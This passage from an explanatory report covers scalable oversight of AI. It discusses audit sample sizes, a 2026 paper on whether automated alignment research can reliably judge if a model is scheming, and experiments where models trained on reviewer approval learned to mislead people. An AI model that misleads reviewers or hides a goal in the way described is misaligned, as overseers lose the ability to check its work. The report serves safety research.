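For the new audit, the team needs a fresh random sample of the trained model's answers that includes enough bad ones. With 50 bad answers before training and 50 after, the margin on the change in wrong approvals is about 19 points, just small enough to detect an increase like the one in the reading task. If 30% of answers are bad, this takes about 167 gold labels per audit, or more than 800 hours. If only 5% are bad, it takes 1,000 labels and 5,000 hours, so better models take longer to check. The team should run a first audit early in training. If approval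 has risen but the gold labels show no improvement, it should stop training and collect new labels before continuing.

### When nobody can provide a gold label

All these checks assume that somebody can make a sound judgment given enough time. That may not be true of the work that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). One of them, Geoffrey Irving, also co-wrote the papers on prover-estimator debate. The paper discusses plans to have AI agents do more and more of the research on keeping AI systems safe. This research would end in an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents have no hidden goals of their own.

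Much of this research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some of these are easy to judge anyway, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, people's judgment is systematically wrong. For example, researchers may have to decide how much a model's honesty in a test reveals about its behaviour in real use. They can't settle the question by releasing a possibly dangerous model and seeing what it does. If agents learn from reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers tend to miss, as in Wen's experiments. The agents may also make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, and produce more work than anyone has time to check.

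Even if every study is sound, someone has to combine the results. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all miss the model when that assumption is false, the chance is about 10%. Studies by copies of the same agent are especially likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not notice which ones.

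Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing oversight method is known to work for such tasks. After a task is broken down, someone still has to judge how relevant each experiment is, and experts may disagree. Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all rely on a person being able to judge the smallest pieces correctly. Most versions also have no good way to combine uncertain results that depend on one another. Prover-estimator debate, which uses joint probabilities, only partly solves this problem.

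The other option is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But without a way to judge the new tests, nobody can confirm that the skill carried over.

This argument is about what could go wrong, and the paper does not measure how often it does. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true. The argument is also stronger for safety assessments than for most other work, because a developer that wrongly declares a dangerous model safe may have no chance to correct the mistake. In science and business, a gold label arrives eventually, because later experiments usually expose mistakes and a bad plan loses money.

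The most practical reply, from the same paper, is to test oversight methods on fuzzy tasks with known answers. Some would be sandwiching tasks, which experts can judge but non-experts can't. Others would come from finished research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from the middle of a project and compare its progress with that of the people who finished it. In a third kind of test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with a model's help.

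Success at detecting hidden errors may not carry over to errors that arise in training. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method based on a model's internal activity. On faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, it scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Tests of reviewers should therefore include mistakes from models trained on human approval, on tasks where a gold label can confirm the mistakes.
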